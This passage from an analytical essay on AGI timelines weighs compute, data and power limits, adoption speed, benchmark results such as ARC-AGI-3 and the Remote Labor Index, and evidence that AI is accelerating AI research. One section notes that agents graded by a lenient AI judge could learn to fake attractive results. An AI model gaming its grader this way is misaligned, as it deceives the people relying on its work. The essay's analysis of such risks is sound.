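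Sarma and colleagues say the assumptions behind long timelines will need revision if AI can complete multi-week software projects on its own, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Success on the software projects would count strongly against Patel's argument, because people learn a lot during a multi-week project. It would count much less against LeCun's, since he has already conceded that AI can code.

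### Data, power, chips and money

*AI Goes Mainstream*, published on 10 November, is a prominent recent statement about the limits of scaling. It is the third report from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a project run from Stanford University in which a panel of experts reviews the field every five years. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel thinks that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that compute for frontier models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

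The panel's finding is milder than "running out of road". According to the list of findings reproduced in Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026), these constraints are "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute" (another name for test-time compute). This change of method has been under way since 2024 and has coincided with faster progress on METR's tasks. The panel also thinks AI has cut some research from years to months or weeks, according to idw's German summary, *AI100 Langzeitstudie untersucht, wie sich KI entwickelt hat* (2026). Its last finding is that if the present pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did. The AI100 report therefore supports the claim that one way of improving models is reaching its limits, but it is weak evidence that AGI will come late.

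In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that about 300 trillion tokens of public human-written text are usable for training, and expected developers to use them up between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. Under the usual rule for using compute efficiently, a developer with four times the compute doubles both the size of the model and the amount of text. If training compute grows fourfold a year, the text needed therefore doubles each year, and rises from 15 trillion to 300 trillion tokens after 4.3 doublings, in the second half of 2028. Developers can also reuse text. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) that up to four passes over the same material work almost as well as fresh material, which would delay the shortage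 by another two years.

On these figures, developers would run out of text around 2030, or later if Kaplan is right that outsiders overestimate how much compute companies use for training. Reinforcement learning avoids the shortage in coding and mathematics, where a program can generate millions of problems and mark the answers. It helps much less with work that only an experienced person can judge, such as deciding whether a research question is worth asking. In those fields developers are short of reliable feedback, which more text would not provide.

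Electricity looks like a harder limit. According to Quartz, AI data centres had 29.6 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, roughly New York State's peak demand. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued, and chips did 40% more calculation per watt each year, the power needed would grow about 2.4-fold a year and reach some 390 gigawatts by the end of 2028. That is about four-fifths of the average electricity use of the United States, and nobody is going to build that much capacity in three years.

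Public opposition also makes AI data centres harder to build. Constantin reports that American voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. A single Taiwanese foundry makes almost all leading AI chips, according to Stanford HAI, so one war or earthquake could set back every laboratory at once. A forecaster who puts the chance of such an event at a few per cent a year should slightly lower her probability of early AGI, whatever she thinks of the technology.

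The growth of compute also depends on continued investment. The AI100 panel writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", and finds no sign of its economic effects in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns. Stanford HAI reports that revenue is rising at historically fast rates, but that compute costs and infrastructure spending have also reached record levels. It estimates that American consumers get $172 billion a year in value from generative AI. Most of the tools are free or nearly so, which may explain why AI can be worth a lot to its users without showing up in company accounts, but value that users don't pay for can't repay the debt on data centres. If investors lost patience in 2027 or 2028, compute would stop growing well before it reached physical limits.

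Todd agrees with much of this, since he also expects compute to grow far more slowly after about 2028. He disagrees with the people who stress shortages about how much AI will achieve before then and how fast it can improve afterwards. The best reply to the shortage argument is Kaplan's statement that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress. But research on algorithms also needs compute, and no one outside the companies can say how much of that progress would continue in a real shortage.

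A slowdown in the growth of compute would show whether the argument from shortages is right. If that growth drops to 1.5-fold in 2028 and the length of task that agents can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months through 2030, the argument would be wrong, at least about how shortages affect progress. If progress slows within a year or so of the slowdown in compute, the argument would be largely right. If AGI arrives in 2028, before the shortages have taken effect, they would be real but too late to delay it.

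### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since electricity and the internet are normal technologies in their sense. They mean that AI will change the economy through the same slow process as its predecessors, over decades, and that people can steer it along the way. They distinguish three things that the phrase "AI progress" runs together:

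- methods, such as a more capable LLM;
- applications, the products that developers build with those methods, such as a tool that drafts medical notes;
- adoption, in which people and organisations take up the applications and rearrange their work around them.

A laboratory can improve a method in months. An application takes longer because its developers have to find out how it fails in real conditions, and they have to do this slowly where failures can kill people. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis that the software company Epic sold to American hospitals. When outside researchers tested it, it missed two-thirds of cases. Self-driving cars are a more recent example. Google began its project in 2009, and 17 years later the cars operate at scale but, as UNU notes, in favourable conditions and with people on call to help remotely.

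Adoption is even slower, and they draw on the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to every machine. The first owners to electrify replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft and belts, which gained them very little. The large gains came when each machine had its own small motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. That required new buildings, new jobs and managers who thought differently, and took about forty years.

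Almost nothing in this account rules out AGI by 2031 if AGI is defined by capability alone. If a system scored 100% on Hendrycks's psychological test in 2030, that would be an advance in methods, and Narayanan and Kapoor could still expect slow adoption. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no threshold of capability would set off sudden economic effects, so a company's announcement that it had crossed one would give governments and firms very little guidance. LEAP's definition is a harder case because it requires somebody to sell the system at a tolerable price.

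Narayanan and Kapoor's view is incompatible with full automation of labour by 2031. This is true even if full automation only has to be feasible, which is all that Grace and colleagues ask about. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an application becomes reliable through use, as its developers learn from failures that no laboratory test would have revealed. A machine would need years on real wards, for instance, before it could outperform nurses. Slow adoption would therefore delay the capability itself in occupations that full automation has to include.

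The usual reply is that software spreads much faster than factories could be rewired. Stanford HAI reports that generative AI has reached nearly 53% adoption, spreading faster than the personal computer or the internet did. That comparison slightly favors AI, since new chatbot users already have the computer and internet connection that earlier adopters had to buy. It also counts users rather than hours of use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of all working hours. Use has grown since, and the AI100 panel now counts software development, mathematics and the creative industries among the fields AI is already transforming. In those fields, unlike in hospitals, courts and power stations, one person can adopt a tool without asking a regulator, and mistakes are rarely fatal.

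A more serious reply is that a sufficiently capable AI could join a firm as a remote employee and use the same software as everyone else, so the firm would have little to rebuild. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded part of this. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a late 2025 essay written with Kokotajlo and others, they agreed that AI able to do everything people can do would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Kokotajlo and his AI 2027 co-authors agreed that such a system might not arrive this decade. The remaining disagreement is largely about capability, and about whether developers can build such a system without the long experience in real workplaces that Narayanan and Kapoor think necessary.

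Revenue is probably the best early test of their view that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did. A technology that spread that slowly could not earn anything close to the $10 trillion a year that Todd's extrapolation reaches around the end of 2030, and even $3 trillion would be hard to reconcile with such slow adoption. It would also count against their view if, by 2031, machines did most of the work in a large occupation with lives at stake, such as long-distance trucking or hospital diagnosis, and no person checked each decision.

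## How close present systems are to AGI

Some people in the industry think AGI already exists. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", as Revell reports. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He went further in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang wrote on X that AGI had arrived.

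Huang's company, Nvidia, sells chips used to train AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. The Next Web (2026) reports that the rest of his post was about the 100,000-plus Nvidia processors on which OpenAI trained Astra, and that he was replying to the head of the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Texas. According to TechSpot, this was his second such announcement this year; in the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. He could still be right, but this is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

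It is also unclear what either man was claiming. Revell reports that Huang and Nvidia have used "AGI" for a system that gets top marks in professional exams in a range of fields, a much lower bar than any definition forecasters use. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), when a journalist asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer had any bearing on the company's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept, a description that gives no way to test whether a system qualifies.

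Within hours, Gary Marcus replied that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, which quotes Marcus, sides with Huang on the main point and accuses the critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the psychological definition of AGI that Hendrycks and colleagues published, then turned to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. The complaint about the ten tasks is fair, since very few well-educated adults could do some of them, such as writing a book of Pulitzer Prize quality. But it isn't enough to defend Huang's claim, because Marcus could return to the definition he co-wrote, which Astra probably doesn't meet either.

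The AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, made a more systematic attempt in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). It compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. These include Steve Wozniak's Coffee Test, in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen, and Nils Nilsson's Employment Test, in which it must do ordinary human jobs. The Society found results relevant to several proposed ingredients of general intelligence, such as mathematics and learning in unfamiliar surroundings. For other ingredients it found no direct evaluation of Astra, and for Turing's test it found results only for earlier GPT models. It also says that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, so its comparison could undermine a confident claim but could not settle whether Astra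 is an AGI.

OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the two statements. The Society points out that a more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra helped to formalise and check it. A company's systems may therefore have more abilities together than any one of them has, but most definitions of AGI require a single system.

### A score for each mental ability

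Hendrycks and colleagues offer the most detailed measurement of the distance. They marked OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten abilities, each worth ten points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
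| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier. At that pace, the remaining 43 points would take until early 2029, but the table gives good reason to doubt this projection. Most of the gains came from adding images and sound and from better reasoning and mathematics. GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4 in three abilities (storing memories, retrieving them, and speed), which account for 23 of the 43 missing points.

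Both models lost points on retrieval because they hallucinate, meaning that they state falsehoods with confidence. Storage is the more serious gap, and both models scored zero on it. It is tested with questions any colleague could answer, such as what address someone mentioned earlier today or what happened in the film they watched together last weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. They warn that a system with a total of 90% but zero for storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile along with the total.

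*AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) examines what it would take to close each gap. Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering would close all of them except storage. On one test of spatial reasoning, for instance, OpenAI's models had improved from 43.8% to 70.8% in fifteen months, against 88.9% for people. Models also score 15 to 40 points higher on a visual IQ test when someone describes the puzzles in words, which suggests that they reason well enough but perceive images poorly. For storage, Khoja and Hiscott expected to need a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Adam Khoja, who is also one of Hendrycks's co-authors, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. He has since written that newer models make him more confident in those figures.

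Calling a breakthrough "standard" before anyone has made it is somewhat optimistic. The forecast is also harder to assess because the Hendrycks and colleagues website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, not for any 2026 model.

Memory has improved somewhat in the meantime, mostly through software that developers attach to a model to save facts from past conversations and find the relevant ones when a new question comes in. Using one of these systems, described in *Cognis* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 answered 92.4% of the questions correctly in a test on long chat histories. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) compares six memory systems on tests borrowed from psychology, such as whether later misinformation corrupts an earlier memory, and reports scores from 42.8% to 95.5%. All six were much better at supplying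 the current version of a fact than at recalling where it came from.

A model with good add-on memory could surely tell a user what address she mentioned this morning, so rescoring today's systems would probably give them a few points for storage, though how many is a matter of judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long prompts and search tools as workarounds that hide a missing ability, and they doubt these will work over weeks of accumulated experience. Saved notes also do little for skills that come with practice, as Dwarkesh Patel argued with his example of the saxophone student.

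### Games without instructions

ARC Prize, a non-profit that builds reasoning tests, is more interested in how quickly a system learns. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for puzzle skill, and found that people can solve every game.

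In the spring, AI models could solve hardly any of the games in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43% and Opus 4.7 a score of 0.18%. By Astra's launch, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to Pickr's *ChatGPT moves to Astra in 6, but is it any smarter?* Astra then scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software that connected it to the games.

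Programmers call this software a harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write during a game, and its private reasoning is discarded between requests. The second harness uses OpenAI's own features to keep the private reasoning from request to request and to condense the earlier conversation when it grows too long.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's features |
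|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Extra reasoning effort made little difference when Astra's working was kept. When it was not kept, the model had to work out the game again and again, and extra effort helped a lot. In the bottom row, the model was set to do no private reasoning, so it should have had little to keep, yet its score still rose by more than 60 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the conversation itself.

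Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, counts the difference in scores against OpenAI's result, which seems too harsh. The second harness gives Astra no hints about the games and only lets it remember what it has already worked out, as every human player could. Its best run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000. ARC Prize has reasons for keeping the standard harness, which treats every company's models alike, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the 99.9% score with the second harness is the better guide to what a customer can get from the system. The standard score of 62.7% shows how heavily the model still depends on someone else's software for its memory.

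The most surprising result is that Astra, with OpenAI's features and maximum effort, used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had expected that AI would eventually succeed at the games, but would continue to need far more trial and error than people. Once trained, Astra learned these games from less experience than a person needs. Its training did use vastly more experience than a person needs, which is a common argument against present methods.

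ARC Prize still declines to call Astra AGI, and said when it launched the benchmark that a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals. Astra impressed the testers by inventing a compact notation for keeping track of the games. A person who plays fifty such games gets better at them, but Huxiu points out that Astra discards its notation after each task and cannot build on it in the next.

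### Work that clients paid for

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from paid jobs that freelancers had already completed. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, it contains 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $580 per project. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only the voiceover. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and attempts the whole project. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the agent's work at least as good.

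In October 2025 the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects, or six out of 240. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* gave 41.3%, or 99 projects, for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra, which Huang greeted as AGI, therefore fell short of the professional on nearly four projects in five.

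Some of the increase since 2025 comes from giving agents a better setup. For its July results, the Center gave each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. But results for the three models tested this way ranged from 6.3% to 15.8%, so the choice of model also matters.

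The human standard also makes AI systems look slightly further from human level than they are. Each project is judged against the original professional's work, so the professionals score 100% by definition. If a second freelancer did the same job from the same brief, judges would presumably prefer the original some of the time. Human-level performance on the index is therefore below 100%, though surely well above 41%.

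Failed attempts also cost money. The Center allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At a 15.8% success rate, a client who used it for every project could spend up to $950 for each acceptable result, which is more than the freelancer charged. At a 41.3% success rate and the same budget, the maximum would be $363. The client would also have to pay someone to check which results were acceptable.

In coding, people usually find that tasks that take a person longer are harder for an agent, and forecasts based on time horizons rely on this. The Center looked for the same pattern in its projects and did not find it. Agents did as well on the longest jobs as on the shortest, or slightly better. They could finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, yet they failed at things a professional does quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music or trying out a real-time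 game. Length doesn't seem to be what makes these projects difficult, which is a problem for forecasts that date the automation of remote work by counting doublings in task length.

The automation rate also allows a rough extrapolation. Success rates tend to follow an S-shaped curve as they rise from 0% to 100%, and a logistic curve through the first and latest scores would reach 90% around September 2027. This estimate is weak because it relies on only two scores. The remaining projects may also be the ones that need good hearing or a designer's visual judgment, in which case they will take longer to automate. Even so, anyone who expects AI to be unable to do most self-contained remote work in 2031 has to explain why an increase from six projects to 99 in about a year would stop.

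### Why good test scores go with failed projects

According to the AGI Society, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well agents operate ordinary computer programs. Both scores are far above its 21% on freelance projects.

Contamination is a commonly suspected cause of inflated test scores. If a model's training text includes test questions, or close copies of them, the model can answer from memory. Sarma and colleagues say that researchers have documented this across widely used tests, and that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because models reach the top of the scale. Hendrycks and colleagues, who advise testers to reword the questions, add that companies sometimes train on material very similar to a test to raise their scores.

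Cheating of this kind cannot explain the best results. Open problems in mathematics had no known answers to train a model on, and ARC Prize also ran Astra on games it keeps private. Practice on similar material might explain more. A company can prepare a model for a style of test without seeing the questions, but no company prepares its model for a job as specific as one tree surgeon's advertisement.

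A better explanation is that tests favour work with clear answers. A proof is either valid or invalid, and a player can tell when a level is finished. It is harder to establish whether a ring looks elegant, as the Center found when it tried to replace its human judges with an AI. The Center adjusted the AI judge until its pass rate for older models matched the human judges' 3.3%. But when tested on newer models, the AI judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 6.3% and 8.3% for the human judges. It ranked the models in nearly the right order but passed far too many of the best models' projects.

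In one project, for example, a client asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, while the 3D model that should have produced it was a crude, misshapen block. Anyone who opened the model in the right program would have noticed, but AI judges are bad at operating such programs. Reinforcement learning depends on reliable grading, so a company that trained its agents with this judge would risk teaching them to fake attractive results. However, the best automation rate rose from 15.8% to 41.3% in about four months, so Anthropic must have found some way to improve its models at this work.

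Uneven abilities are a bigger problem in a job than in an exam, where nine right answers out of ten still earn 90%. A designer who does nine parts of a project well and botches the tenth has not finished it. The agents often fail this way on the index. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but the Center still called it unprofessional because the prongs that hold the stone were carelessly modelled.

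Present agents are also unreliable. By METR's measurements, the tasks they can complete 80% of the time are much shorter than those they can complete half the time, and few employers would keep someone who failed at one assignment in five. Small mistakes also accumulate when nobody corrects them. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran on its own. The AI fell behind on the rent and approved leave requests uncritically, and the shop lost $62,000 in its first four months. The loss by itself proves little, since many new shops lose money. The late rent is stronger evidence of unreliability, because paying rent is a simple task that someone has to remember every month.

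Nearly all of this evidence involves memory. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories, and Astra's result on the games rose by about 36 points at the same effort once the software preserved its working. The Remote Labor Index consists of self-contained projects, so the agent doesn't have to remember a client's tastes or what a colleague said months earlier. Most salaried jobs do require this, so an automation rate for ordinary employment would probably be lower than 41.3%.

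The best evidence that AGI is here, or very nearly here, is the variety of tasks at which systems have improved. Between spring and November, the leading models went from almost no success to near-perfection at unfamiliar games, solved famous open problems in mathematics, and more than doubled their success at freelance work. A narrow technique would not have produced all of these gains. The best evidence against this view is that the most capable system on the index still fails to match an ordinary professional in 59% of projects, even though someone has already defined each project in a brief.

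### Which definitions present systems meet

Present systems probably satisfy the loose definition that Revell attributes to Huang and Nvidia, since language models are especially good at passing written exams. They fall short of the more demanding definitions, some by much more than others.

| Definition | Met? | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Top marks in professional exams, Huang and Nvidia | Probably | None |
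| Learning any skill as efficiently as a person, ARC Prize | Only in small games | Unmeasured elsewhere |
| Most economically valuable work, OpenAI | No | About 9 points below half of self-contained remote projects; more for other work |
| A well-educated adult, Hendrycks and colleagues | No | 43 points for GPT-5, probably fewer for the best 2026 models |
| 90% of non-physical tasks in each desk occupation, LEAP | No | Roughly 49 points, using the Remote Labor Index as a stand-in |
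| Every task or every occupation, Grace and colleagues | No | Very large, because of physical work |

The estimates for OpenAI's definition and for LEAP both overstate how close present systems are to AGI. OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people, but the index also counts a tie as a success, and it covers freelance design and programming, which make up a small part of the economy. LEAP compares the system with a professional in the top tenth of the field, while the index compares it with whichever freelancer got the job. LEAP also requires success in every desk occupation separately, so one difficult occupation could delay the date for years.

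Present systems are probably closer to meeting Hendrycks's definition than any other except the exam standard. It requires only the abilities of an educated adult, and companies are working on nearly all of those that present systems lack. The standards set by Grace and colleagues are the furthest away, because a machine that meets them must also nurse patients and repair roofs, and robots are far from being able to do either.

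## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Most of the extrapolations so far assume that AI will keep improving at its present pace, but it will improve faster if AI speeds up AI research. No other disputed assumption affects a five-year forecast as much. If the pace doubled, the next five years would bring as much progress as ten years at the present pace. A forecaster who thinks AGI is eight years away at the present pace, in late 2034, would then expect it in late 2030.

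The leading AI companies use AI in their research, but experts disagree about where this will lead. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, describes one camp that expects fully automated research and perhaps a rapid rise in capabilities, and another that sees these tools as a mundane extension of earlier software.

### The feedback loop and its brakes

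An AI company improves its models by thinking of changes, writing code to test them, running experiments and keeping what works. A model that does some of this work helps the company finish a better model sooner, and the better model can do more of the work. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if it keeps accelerating.

Compute is one limit on how much AI can speed up AI research. An agent might write the code for a hundred experiments in an afternoon, but if the company's chips can run only ten that week, the other ninety have to wait. Partial automation also helps less than people expect, because the steps that aren't automated still take as long as before. Suppose a project takes ten weeks: five of coding, and five of choosing what to test, waiting for results and interpreting them. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project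 takes five and a half weeks, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI makes the coding instant, the project still takes five weeks.

Thomas Kwa of METR considers a similar case in a post about Anthropic. Kwa argues that if the other half of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can't more than double the output of code. But according to *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), Anthropic reports that its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI, so the bottleneck can't be strict. Engineers probably write code for ideas they would once have rejected without testing, and much of that code is worth less than what they wrote before. Anthropic says the figure probably doesn't mean its engineers are eight times as productive.

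The other thing that slows progress is that ideas get harder to find, because researchers pursue the easy ones first. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of AI ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research 40% faster, but the next one takes 25% more work. The second doubling then takes 10.7 months (12 × 1.25 ÷ 1.4) and the third 9.6, so progress speeds up. If each doubling makes research only 20% faster, the second takes 12.5 months and the third 13, so progress slows down even though AI helps more every year.

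### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November, is the most thorough attempt so far to measure from inside a company how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

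The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

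The estimate is fairly sensitive to choices METR had to make. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could still see an unchanged trend apart from one jump at Claude Mythos. That reading no longer fits the data once the unreleased models are included.

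AI's share of the acceleration is harder to establish. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably contributed to the part that began in late 2025.

Progress has sped up before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change came around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Another Epoch AI analysis found that separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models best fit three measures of progress, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as steeply. A new method can therefore double the pace by itself. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so its doubling is in addition to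 the earlier one. However, Anthropic may have found another such method and kept it secret.

METR may know whether it did. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgment even more for the 80% figure than for the doubling.

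METR has at least been willing to contradict Anthropic. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

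Anthropic's safety policy also has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. In an amended share-sale filing on 10 November, the company agreed that it had, but cited what it expects from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

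METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stresses that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The two findings are compatible if AI is still mostly helping people work faster.

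### Task success at OpenAI and a steady pace at Google

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of work. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of the time at complex code for running models.

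A rise in the agents' success rate from 23% to 46% can much more than double the time saved, because someone has to check the failures too. If researchers give agents a hundred three-hour tasks and checking each attempt takes half an hour, a 23% success rate saves 69 hours of work but requires 50 hours of checking, a net saving of 19 hours out of 300. At 46%, the net saving is 88 hours, and the researchers get through the tasks about 1.4 times as fast. If checking is that slow, this may help explain why the benefit seems to have arrived suddenly.

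But OpenAI's figure doesn't measure the speed of research. Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and they probably choose harder ones as agents improve, so the true improvement may be larger than the figure indicates. They may also have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, which would inflate the figure.

A controlled experiment would avoid some of these problems. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR (2026) reported in February that a follow-up showed some evidence of a speed-up but had several problems. Developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. METR thinks developers now gain more from AI than they did in early 2025, but considers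 its data very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

Surveys give far higher figures than METR's follow-up, which had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times. In April, Anthropic's employees reported an average fourfold speed-up in coding. METR's figure is probably too low because of who took part. The survey figure is probably too high. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing, and noted that people struggle to estimate their own speed-up accurately. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay from the spring, gives figures in between, putting the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at 1.4 times at the start of the year and 1.6 times a few months later.

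By contrast, Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, although AI has begun to automate parts of it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Argon scored above the steadily rising trend on the company's internal capabilities index. Google attributed the higher score to more compute and organisational investment.

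A month later, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. AI could be responsible for much of the progress even if a graph of that progress is a straight line. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace.

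The companies disagree in large part because they measured different things. OpenAI counted finished tasks and Google looked at the whole process, so both can be right. Coding can become ten times faster, for example, while the whole project still takes more than half as long as before. But Google and METR measured roughly the same thing, so their disagreement more likely reflects a real difference between companies. Anthropic's models may be better at research, or its staff may hand over more of the work. A modest acceleration would also be easy to miss in a noisy index.

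The incentives behind each statement also depend on where it was made. A safety report that found dramatic acceleration would raise awkward questions about safeguards, while a laboratory's leader giving an interview has good reason to make progress sound fast. Anthropic has mixed incentives because investors like speed, but the company had promised to act if it passed a threshold. All of these statements have some value as evidence, but METR's estimate deserves the most weight because an outside group made it, though it applies to only one company.

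### The AI Futures Model

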